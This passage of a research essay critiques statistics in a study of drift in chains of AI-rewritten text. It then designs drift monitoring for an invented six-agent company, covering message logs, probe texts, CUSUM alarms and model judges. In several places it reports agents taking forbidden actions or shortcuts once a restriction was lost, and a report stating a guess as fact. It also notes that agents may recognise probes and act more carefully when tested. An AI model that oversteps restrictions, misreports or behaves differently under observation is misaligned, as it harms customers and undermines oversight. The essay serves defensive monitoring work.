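Longer chains help if the pull toward the attractor continues. At a constant rate, a slope of 0.90 after 50 steps falls to 0.66 after 200. Choosing source texts whose average is close to the suspected attractor also helps, because when the final average equals the source average, the line crosses the diagonal at that average whatever its slope.

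### What the tests can and can't establish

In a random walk, the estimated slopes scatter evenly around 1. About half of them would therefore meet Perez and colleagues' lenient criterion for an attractor by chance, and scoring errors would raise that share. Random walks alone are very unlikely to have led all 72 combinations to meet the criterion, but for any single combination, a better criterion is that the confidence interval for the slope excludes 1.

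Perez and colleagues also used Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to see whether the scores kept changing after the first step. Each test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the 100 scores after step 1 and the 100 scores after a later step. Comparing 49 later steps for each of 72 combinations takes 3,528 tests. With 100 independent scores on each side, a gap of about 0.19 is significant at the 5 per cent level. If each set of 100 scores carries only as much information as 24 independent scores, the gap has to be about 0.39.

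There is also an error in the other direction. Both sets of scores come from the same chains, so they resemble each other more than two independent samples would, which can hide a real change. We can't tell from the p-values alone which error is larger.

Perez and colleagues argue that they don't need to correct for the number of tests, because they rely on the general downward trend in the p-values rather than on any single one. This would be more convincing if the steps were independent, but each text is a rewrite of the previous one, so a chance shift early in the chain can produce a long series of low p-values.

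A permutation test accounts for both kinds of dependence. The researcher picks one later step in advance, then tosses a coin for each source text. On heads, all of that text's step-1 scores swap places with its scores from the later step. Repeating the coin tosses a few thousand times shows how large the gap between the two steps tends to be when their order makes no difference.

A further problem is that the Bayesian model treats the 72 strengths as separate observations, although all 18 toxicity strengths depend mainly on the same five comments. The interval of 0.24 to 0.47 for the difference between toxicity and length therefore covers variation between models and instructions, but not the chance that five other comments would have behaved differently. Comparisons between instructions are less affected because every instruction had the same source texts. Resampling the source texts and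 repeating the whole analysis, including the Bayesian model, would include this uncertainty in the final intervals.

### Checking how wide the priors are

In Perez and colleagues' comparisons of attractor position, each effect of a model or an instruction has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two such effects has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Before any data arrive, its 95 per cent interval is therefore:

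±1.96 × 1.41 = ±2.77

That interval is 5.54 wide. If the data are informative, the published intervals should be much narrower.

| Property | Comparison | Published interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positivity | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 | −0.10 to 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Difficulty | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 | −2.60 to 2.85 | 5.46 |
| Length | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 | −1.87 to 3.68 | 5.55 |
| Length | "Rephrase" and "take inspiration" | −4.18 to 1.33 | 5.51 |

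The data made the interval for positivity about 11 times narrower than the prior, but hardly changed the intervals for difficulty and length. This is probably because positions of several hundred characters are extremely improbable under these priors, so the model can fit them only with a very high noise estimate, which gives the data almost no weight. Even if two models' length attractors were 300 characters apart, their intervals would look much the same.

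Subtracting the average from all the positions for a property, then dividing by their standard deviation, would put them on a scale that suits the priors. Running the model once without data is also a quick way to check the priors. To show that two models agree, a researcher would also have to state in advance what difference is too small to matter, perhaps 20 characters, and then find that the interval for the difference between the models lies entirely within that limit in either direction.

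### How much the robustness checks settle

Perez and colleagues checked their results with 100 source texts instead of 20, which at r = 0.8 raises the number of independent points from 24 to 119. Nearly all the attractor strengths and positions stayed similar, which is good evidence that using 20 texts didn't distort the results for Llama3-8B.

The five rewordings of each instruction are just as valuable, because a single wording is also a sample of one. If "reword this text" and "rephrase this text" had led to different attractors, a result for "rephrase" would have applied only to that wording. The values for the original instructions fell inside or near the range of the five rewordings.

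Neither check could detect an error that affects all the texts alike. The 100 texts came from the same collections, through the same procedure, and had the same scorers, so noise in the scores and their bunching near 0 would have flattened both sets of lines. Both checks also used only Llama3-8B, so they don't test the comparisons between models.

### Spending 5,000 model calls

Twenty source texts, five runs and 50 steps take 5,000 model calls for each model and instruction. A calculation can show whether another division of the same budget would do better. Suppose that:

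- φ is 0.95, so the true half-life is 13.5 steps
- the source texts' scores have a standard deviation of 2, and their average is at the attractor
- each source text settles at a slightly different level, with a standard deviation of 1
- the runs of one source text settle with a standard deviation of 1 around its level

The last two assumptions make the source text responsible for just under half of the variance after 50 steps, as in the experiment on emotional intensity. With K source texts and m runs of each, the standard error of the slope is:

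√{[(1 − s)² + (1 − s²)/m] / 4K}

The first term inside the square brackets comes from differences in level between the source texts, and more runs don't reduce it. The second comes from randomness between runs. The 4 is the variance of the source scores, so doubling their standard deviation halves the error.

The table gives the typical 95 per cent range for the half-life and the margin of error for the position, both estimated from only the source and final texts.

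| Source texts | Runs of each | Steps | Half-life | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 50 | under 122 | ±1.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 50 | under 30 | ±0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | under 22 | ±0.3 |
| 50 | 5 | 20 | 10 to 18 | ±0.3 |
| 250 | 1 | 20 | 11 to 16 | ±0.2 |
| 500 | 1 | 10 | 12 to 15 | ±0.2 |

The 50-step designs give no lower limit for the half-life, because only 8 per cent of the initial difference remains at the end and the interval for the slope includes 0. Scoring the texts at step 20 as well would require no extra model calls, and it would narrow the range for the half-life to between 8 and 22 steps in the design with 20 texts.

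By these figures, 500 texts with one short run each would be best, but that design relies on φ being constant, and ten steps are too few to show whether the pull continues. With one run per text, the researcher also can't separate the spread between runs from the spread between sources, and so can't tell one attractor from several. The design also requires finding 500 suitable source texts.

A mixed design avoids most of these problems:

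1. Run 80 source texts twice each for 20 steps, which takes 3,200 calls.
2. Choose 30 of those texts, spread over the whole range of scores, and continue both runs of each for another 30 steps. This takes the other 1,800 calls.

The first part would put the half-life between about 10 and 18 steps and the position within 0.3 points, which is about as precise as using 50 texts with five runs. The second part tests whether the pull continues. If it continues at a constant rate, the slope should fall from 0.36 at step 20 to 0.08 at step 50. If the slope does fall that much, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the 30 continued texts will show a significant fall.

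The design also tolerates a wrong guess about φ. If φ were actually 0.99 and the spreads were the same, the range for the half-life would be about 53 to 98 steps, around a true value of 69. The design would need more source texts if their levels varied more, and more ratings of each source text if the judge were noisier.

Running the planned analysis on simulated scores is worthwhile before paying for any model calls. One set of simulations should use the expected attractor, and another a random walk with the same scoring errors and the same minimum and maximum scores. If the analysis finds an attractor in much more than 5 per cent of the random walks, the method needs fixing before the experiment starts.

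## How could an organisation of AI agents monitor drift in its working traffic?

An organisation of AI agents can detect drift if it keeps good records of its messages and regularly sends probe texts with known contents and scores through the same system. This works even though the organisation can't repeat every job a hundred times to see how much the result varies, its customers write whatever they like, and its models and instructions change during the year.

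In an invented example, a dental clinic emails the company that runs its booking software, asking it to move 12,400 patient records to a new server on the weekend of 14 March, but only after the clinic's data officer has approved the move in writing. The clinic adds that appointment reminders may be failing for about one patient in ten, and that an update in January might be the cause.

Six agents handle the request. An intake agent summarises it, a planner turns the summary into a plan, and a dispatcher splits the plan into two tasks. One worker prepares the move while another looks into the reminders. A reporter then combines their results into a report for the human account manager. According to the report, the records will move on the weekend of 14 March and the January update caused the reminder fault. The report omits the need for approval and presents a guess as fact.

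### What to record

To find out where this happened, the company needs every text between the email and the report. The table shows what to store for each message, using the plan as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Job and message number | Job 881, message 3 |
| Messages it came from | Message 2, the summary |
| Shared notes the agent read | The clinic's customer file, version 14 |
| Text as sent and as received | Both in full |
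| Model and settings | Exact model version, temperature 1 |
| Instruction | Planner instruction, version 7 |

The clinic's email goes into the log word for word as message 1, because every later measurement of loss depends on it.

Storing each text both as sent and as received can reveal when the software between two agents has shortened a message or delivered the wrong one. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) had only one copy of each message in their logs, and they point out that detecting altered messages would take a record on both sides of the handoff.

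Many companies will already have part of the monitoring they need. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), commercial monitoring platforms record traces, costs, response times and grades for output quality. *MAS-Lab* (2026), a framework for validating multi-agent systems, adds identifiers that link events across agents and a versioned specification of what each agent is and may do.

Counting completed tasks and acknowledgements is not enough to diagnose a failure, because different failures can produce the same counts. *When the Plan Changes* (2026) constructs three failed simulated runs, each with no completed tasks and one agent that acknowledged a revised plan. In one run, that agent carried on with the old plan. In another, a different agent that had never received the revision did the outdated work. In the third, an agent tried a forbidden shortcut. Each failure needs a different remedy,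 and only the message log shows which one occurred.

### Recovering chains from forks and merges

The company can recover the chains by following the recorded links from the report back to the email. This gives two chains of five steps, one through each worker. Both contain the same summary and plan, so they are not independent runs, and a bad summary damages both.

A fork also makes some losses harmless. The worker who investigates the reminders doesn't need the number of patient records, so leaving it out of that branch is not an error. A checklist has to specify which facts each branch needs and which must reach the report.

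Merges are a bigger problem for the chain model, in which each text has a single predecessor. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which one agent passes on a verified software image and another names a different one. The agent that combines their messages produces a valid deployment file that omits the verified image. Across tests of four models, the pattern of connections between agents explained 7 to 40 per cent of the variance in how far marked information travelled, and merging networks lost more of it than straight chains.

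Some losses are visible only when chains are compared. Suppose the reminder worker finds that the old server must stay on until 20 March, while the other worker plans to switch it off on 15 March. Each may report its own task faithfully, but the conflict goes unnoticed unless both dates reach the reporter.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, measured this kind of loss by planting 73 numerical conflicts in collections of legal documents. They captured the agents' traffic through a local proxy, a program between the agents and the model, and worked out which agent had read and passed on each number. Teams that had to delegate the reading found both conflicting numbers more often than a single agent did (68.7 per cent of cases against 50.2), but flagged the conflict less often (13.2 per cent against 16.2). The worker agents reported both numbers for only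 35.2 per cent of the pairs they had found.

The teams did better than a single agent on conflicts where one worker had read both numbers, and worse where different workers had read them. The company should therefore include some probes whose important facts end up in different branches.

Shared memory connects separate jobs. If the reporter saves "the January update caused the reminder fault" in a shared file, an agent working for another clinic may read it next week and treat it as established. The organisation can solve this by logging each shared note as a message with its own number and a list of its predecessors. The number of ancestors grows quickly, though. If every message draws on five notes and each note on five others, three levels contain 155 texts.

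wildpines' *All My Agents Became the Same Person* (2026) describes something similar in a running system, where agents with different research areas reached identical conclusions after one agent's thesis spread, partly through shared memory. This is an anecdote, but it's a plausible one.

However, similar outputs don't prove that a text has spread. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that came online at the same time chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for a branch of their code. Their shared model and prompt were enough to produce the similarity. The log helps distinguish such cases from spread because it shows whether one agent had read the other's text.

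### Sending probe texts through the system

For this company, a probe is an invented customer email sent to the same inbox as the real ones. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) has a good design to copy. A program generated handoff notes with 12 facts each, such as owners, deadlines and prohibitions. After each of six steps, a fixed model answered 12 questions from the current version of the note, and a program compared the answers with the original facts.

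Zeng told the agents to pass on the complete handoff. A strong model kept at least 97.3 per cent of the facts in every message format, while a very small one kept between 61 and 82 per cent. The company's agents summarise and plan instead of copying, so the company needs to measure how many facts its own agents keep.

To estimate the per-step factor, the company can write several versions of each probe that differ only in how certain the customer is about the cause of the fault. It then scores the certainty of that claim after every step. These invented numbers show the gap between the most and least certain versions:

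| Text | Gap in certainty | Factor for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | 6.0 | |
| Summary | 3.6 | 0.60 |
| Plan | 3.2 | 0.89 |
| Task | 2.9 | 0.91 |
| Worker's result | 2.7 | 0.93 |
| Report | 1.8 | 0.67 |

Multiplying the five factors gives 0.30, so 30 per cent of the original difference reaches the report. The average per-step factor is the fifth root of 0.30, or 0.79, but no step has that factor. Each agent has its own instruction, and most of the loss occurs in the summary and the report. With more than two levels of certainty, the slope of a fitted line is a better estimate than the gap between the extremes.

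Texts that drop the claim have no certainty to score, so the company should count them separately. If the agents tend to drop the least certain claims, the average certainty of the remaining ones will rise even if no agent has reworded them.

Mazumder and colleagues used a simpler probe, a unique code such as DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5, and recorded how far it travelled. Searching for a code takes little compute and needs no judge. But a code can survive after the condition attached to it is lost, so codes can't replace questions about the facts.

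Probes can mislead if agents recognise them, for example because the customer has no history or the request is unusually tidy, and handle them more carefully than real work. One check is to ask a model to pick out the probes from a set that also contains real emails. If it does better than chance, the probes need to look more like real requests. Even if it doesn't, the agents may still respond to a cue that the check didn't detect. Probes adapted from old customer requests, with new names and numbers, should be harder to recognise than probes written from scratch.

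Repeated probes can also contaminate shared memory. When the same invented clinic writes for the tenth time, its customer file may already contain the facts, and an agent could use the file to restore what the summary had lost, so survival would appear to improve. The company should therefore change the details each time and remove the probe's notes afterwards. It must also stop probes from triggering real actions, using a label in the logging software that the agents can't see.

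### Measuring ordinary traffic

Real requests avoid the recognition problem and cover cases that nobody thought to put in a probe, but the requests change over time. If the company signs up hospitals in April, its reports may become longer and more cautious because the work is different, even though the agents themselves have not changed.

Comparing each report with its own source email helps, but subtracting one score from the other doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the agents pull certainty toward 5 and leave 30 per cent of the distance:

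report score = 5 + 0.3 × (source score − 5)

If customers' emails average 4, the reports average 4.7, a rise of 0.7. If the next month's emails average 6, the reports average 5.3, a fall of 0.7. The average change reverses direction even though the agents follow the same rule. A better measure is the distance between each report's score and the score that the line predicts from its source. The company should fit separate lines for different kinds of request, since the pull may differ between them.

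Hafez and colleagues propose a measure that needs neither labelled data nor a healthy baseline to calculate. For a previous message S, a reply A and the message S′ that follows, it is:

ε = 1 − H(S′ | S, A) / H(S′ | S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If knowing the reply removes a quarter of the remaining uncertainty about the next message, ε is 0.25. Swapping each reply for one from another turn of the same conversation lowered the estimated ε by 87 to 92 per cent, so the measure is sensitive to whether consecutive messages belong together.

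For the dental clinic, a drop in ε could mean that the plan no longer depends much on the summary. It wouldn't show whether the plan is right, since a system can consistently do the wrong task. Many conversations were too short to give a clear result. In conversations between a person and a model, only 25 of 58 gave a usable reading for the model's side.

Probes and ordinary traffic are most useful together. If ordinary reports change but the probe results don't, the work has probably changed, or the drift affects a kind of request that the probes don't cover. If the probe results worsen while ordinary reports look stable, a change in the work may be hiding the drift.

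### Setting an alarm

Suppose the company sends the same set of ten probe designs through the system every day, with fresh names and numbers, and records the average number of facts lost out of 12. That takes 60 model calls. It can set up an alarm as follows:

1. Measure the baseline over several weeks without changes. Here it is 3.0 lost facts per probe.
2. Run the same probes repeatedly on one day, with identical inputs and settings, to measure the noise from sampling. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.6 facts, the average of ten has one of about 0.5.
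3. Compare this with the variation between days in the baseline period. If the days vary more, use the larger figure, because something besides sampling also affects the results.
4. Choose the smallest lasting rise worth detecting, here 0.5 facts, and an acceptable rate of false alarms.
5. Add up the daily excess over the baseline with a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart.

The CUSUM chart goes back to E. S. Page's work in 1954, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) explains. If xₜ is the result on day t and μ₀ is the baseline, the running total is:

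Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)

The allowance k is usually half the rise worth detecting, here 0.25. A day adds to the total only if its figure for lost facts is above 3.25, and days below that bring the total back toward zero. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a threshold h, here 2.0.

| Day | Average facts lost | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.35 |
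| 4 | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 1.70 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 2.15 (alarm) |

In this invented run, somebody shortened the intake agent's instruction on day 5. Five slightly bad days in a row look alarming, even though no single day does. The last zero in the running total roughly shows when the trouble began. Here it points to day 3, two days too early.

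*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) gives a formula, due to the statistician David Siegmund, for the average number of tests before an alarm:

(e^(−2ϑb) + 2ϑb − 1) / (2ϑ²)

Here b is h/σ + 1.166, σ is the standard deviation of the daily result, and ϑ is the average daily change in the total, before any reset to zero, divided by σ. With no drift, ϑ is −0.25/0.5, or −0.5, and after a lasting rise of 0.5 facts it is 0.25/0.5, or +0.5.

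| Threshold h | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a rise of 0.5 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 338 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 938 | 10 |
| 3.1 | about 3,100 | 13 |

A rule applied to each day separately would need a limit of about 4.4 lost facts to give as few false alarms as the first row, and would then take 25 days on average to detect the same rise. In *GeomHerd*'s (2026) simulation of slow drift, with false-alarm rates matched, CUSUM had a median delay of 28 steps, against 49 for a single-value rule. Single-day limits are still worth keeping for sudden failures, because a jump of 2 facts would usually cross the limit on the first day, while the running total would usually take two days.

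False alarms add up when an organisation monitors many things. If it runs 100 tests a day, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, it will get one false alarm a day on average. If the tests are independent, 63 per cent of days will have at least one. People soon stop investigating such frequent false alarms. With 100 CUSUM charts, raising the threshold from 2.0 to 3.1 would reduce false alarms from one every three or four days to about one a month. This would delay detection by only about four days, which seems worthwhile.

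These figures assume that the baseline is exact, the days are independent and the noise is roughly normal. A baseline estimated from 25 days has a standard error of 0.1 facts. If the true average is 0.1 above the estimate, false alarms come every 100 days instead of every 338. Shared memory can also make consecutive days resemble each other, which makes long runs of chance deviations in the same direction more common.

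*KAISEN* (2026), which tests drift alarms for clinical risk models, recommends setting the acceptable false-alarm rate in advance. It also recommends calibrating on data from the population where the system will run, and recalibrating when that population changes.

An organisation could also use a threshold that adjusts itself, as *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes for networks of agents. The printed formula must contain a sign error, because it raises the threshold after every step without an alarm and would eventually prevent any alarm. Even with the sign corrected, the threshold could rise along with a slow drift and hide it.

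The company needs a new baseline each time it changes models. Before switching, it should run the old and new models on the same probes to measure how much the switch itself changes the results. Otherwise, resetting the baseline could hide a loss. If three updates in a row raise the average number of lost facts from 3.0 to 3.4, 3.8 and then 4.2, each new baseline makes the latest loss look normal. A fixed limit guards against this, for example a rule that the approval condition must reach the report in at least 99 per cent of probes.

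### Why readers and model judges make poor alarms

Asking the account manager whether the reports still look good would be much simpler. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested how people react to transmitted texts, with about 200 participants for each of five kinds of content. Participants read either original texts or versions that had been through 100 steps and a final rewrite for human readers.

In the sweetener experiment, people found the transmitted texts more credible than the originals. On a scale from 1 to 7, the rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for the hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the assertive one. They also thought the transmitted texts expressed a more appropriate level of confidence. Some of this improvement may be justified, because the originals were deliberately extreme.

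In the separate experiment with the library article, quiz scores fell by about half. Readers did notice that something was missing, and their rating of whether the text gave enough information fell from 3.49 to 2.86. But that general sense doesn't identify the missing facts. After transmission, 78 per cent of readers could still give the cost and 88 per cent the level of public support, while only 2 per cent knew the number of jobs and 1 per cent knew which councilman had objected.

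Readers were better at noticing a loss of balance. Their agreement that a text about a controversial speaker presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46. So people can detect some kinds of drift from the final text alone. A missing condition is harder to detect, because the sentence "The records will move on the weekend of 14 March" makes sense without it.

Judges that are models have the same difficulty if they see only the report. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) warns that model judges also make errors and apply even fixed criteria inconsistently. An update to the judge can set off an alarm when the agents haven't changed. To catch this, the company can have the judge rescore a fixed set of old reports every day.

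Model judges do better with narrow questions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied handoffs in which a missing approval should have stopped an action, as in the clinic's request. Five model judges assessed 240 handoffs. Their majority agreed with the researchers' automatic checker 93 per cent of the time on whether the restriction still applied, but only 65 per cent of the time on whether the handoff still named who was responsible for the approval.

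Waiting for a harmful action can also miss drift. Sun and colleagues gave agents handoffs that had mostly lost the restriction, and the agents chose the forbidden action in 85.2 per cent of runs. Telling the agents to check for authorisation cut this to 1.6 per cent, although the handoffs were just as damaged. The company would see mostly safe outcomes, but an agent that used the same handoff without that check could still take the forbidden action.

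### Small tests and large systems

Suppose the six-agent system works well and the company expands it to 600 agents with shared notes. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason not to assume that the earlier results will hold. The paper has since appeared in *PNAS*, according to an announcement by one author's research group (NERDS, 2026).

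The researchers studied a naming game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words and earn points if they match. Agents remember only their own recent encounters. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers extracted each model's probability of choosing either word for every possible memory, then checked the simulations against games played by the actual models.

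As groups grew, the outcome became more predictable, until every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The group size needed for this ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. With one pair of words, individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred the first, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second, so testing one agent would have led to the wrong prediction.

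The naming game isn't a transmission chain, because its agents meet repeatedly and gain from agreeing. Its result is therefore a warning mainly for systems with shared memory and repeated contact, and less for a short pipeline that runs more often. Some behaviour also seems to carry over between group sizes. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the same type of curve described how agents responded to the majority in groups of 20 to 500, though the strength of the response and the built-in bias changed somewhat with size. The company could run its probes with 6, 20, 60 and 200 agents before going to 600, and stop if the results change abruptly.

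### What to do about drift

The most direct response is to give each agent the customer's email as well as the previous message. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested a version of this in 56 small text games with hidden rules. Eight agents played in turn, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. In one condition, an agent writing its note saw only the previous note and its own game. In another, it could also read the full record of earlier games, but the next agent still received only the note.

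On the ten games with the largest losses, access to the record recovered 70 per cent of the loss for gpt-6.1-sol and 82 per cent for gpt-6-astra. Choosing the worst games probably inflates these figures, since some would have scored better on a second try anyway. Across all 56 games, gpt-6.1-sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or about 61 per cent. Asking for a structured ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open didn't help.

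A small calculation shows why the source can have a lasting effect. Suppose each step normally keeps 80 per cent of a text's distance from the attractor. After five steps, 33 per cent of the original distance remains, and eventually almost none does. If each new score is instead four fifths the usual result and one fifth the source's score, 60 per cent remains after five steps, and the distance levels off at about 56 per cent.

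This makes inputs longer. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* advises the opposite in some cases, such as having one agent read a customer's whole order history and pass on only the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs. That makes sense for a simple lookup. But the first agent could easily consider the clinic's approval condition irrelevant and leave it out, so the main agent should at least be able to open the original.

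Reducing the number of handoffs gives facts fewer chances to get lost. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) describes a task with a deadline of "next Friday". A single agent with all the information in one context got the date right with both models tested, but the multi-agent version failed with both. One model worked out the correct date but lost it in the handoff, and the other passed on a date a week too early. This is only one task, and Zhang and colleagues found that agents free to choose whether to delegate detected more conflicts (24.2 per cent) than either single agents or teams forced to delegate.

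The benefit of removing a handoff also depends on which one is removed. In the invented certainty figures, removing the summary would raise the share that reaches the report from 30 to 50 per cent, while removing the plan would raise it only to 34 per cent, if the other factors stayed the same. They might change, because a planner that reads the email directly has to do some of the summarising itself.

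Structured fields protect particular items when a handoff is compressed. Sun and colleagues found that compression over several simulated steps weakened 97.2 per cent of the restrictions, compared with 27.8 per cent when it kept a fixed set of fields. Adding a field marked "stop" to damaged handoffs reduced forbidden actions from 81.2 per cent to zero, whereas adding only the missing requirement left them at 73.4 per cent.

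Fields can also cause losses when a weak model has to fill them in. The table shows the percentage of facts that survived in three of Zeng's formats.

| Format | Strong model, step 6 | Small model, step 1 | Small model, step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every detail | 100 | 96 | 82 |
| JSON with fixed field names | 99.8 | 80 | 75 |
| Lines with freely chosen labels | 97 | 77 | 62 |

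The small model lost little from the fixed fields after the first step, but it lost so much while filling them in that careful prose still preserved more overall. Fixed fields also preserve mistakes. When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after step 3, the wrong name remained at the end of 97 per cent of the JSON chains. The clinic's approval is probably safest if ordinary software copies the field from message to message and no agent can rewrite it.

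Human review works best when the reviewer has the source email beside the report and can see what is missing. Random checks often miss rare errors. If 2 per cent of reports have lost a condition, a random sample of 20 has only a 33 per cent chance of including at least one of them. It makes more sense to review every report on a request with a stop condition, plus the messages that triggered each alarm.

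### Which parts are untested?

The evidence from deployed systems doesn't settle whether this kind of monitoring works. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on 20 interviews with deployment teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had deployed agents, finds that teams make agents reliable more through the design of the whole system than through new algorithms. This fits with using fixed fields and fewer handoffs. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes adapting the monitoring methods of conventional machine learning to groups of agents. Hafez and colleagues say they haven't evaluated an alarm threshold, a false-alarm rate or a detection delay.

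None of these works tests a CUSUM chart of probe results in a working organisation of language-model agents. The detection times above come from a formula, and real ones may be longer. It is also unclear whether per-step factors from probes match those for real requests, and how often agents would recognise the probes. The experiments on returning to the source and on structured fields used artificial tasks, so it is uncertain how much these methods would help in real work.

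A company could test its drift alarm by causing a small, known drift. In a copy of the system, one person would change the intake agent's instruction on a secret date, for example by halving the permitted length of the summary. The people watching the charts would try to identify when the change happened and which agent it affected. Repeating this with different changes, and with some periods without a change, would let the company measure its detection times and false-alarm rate.
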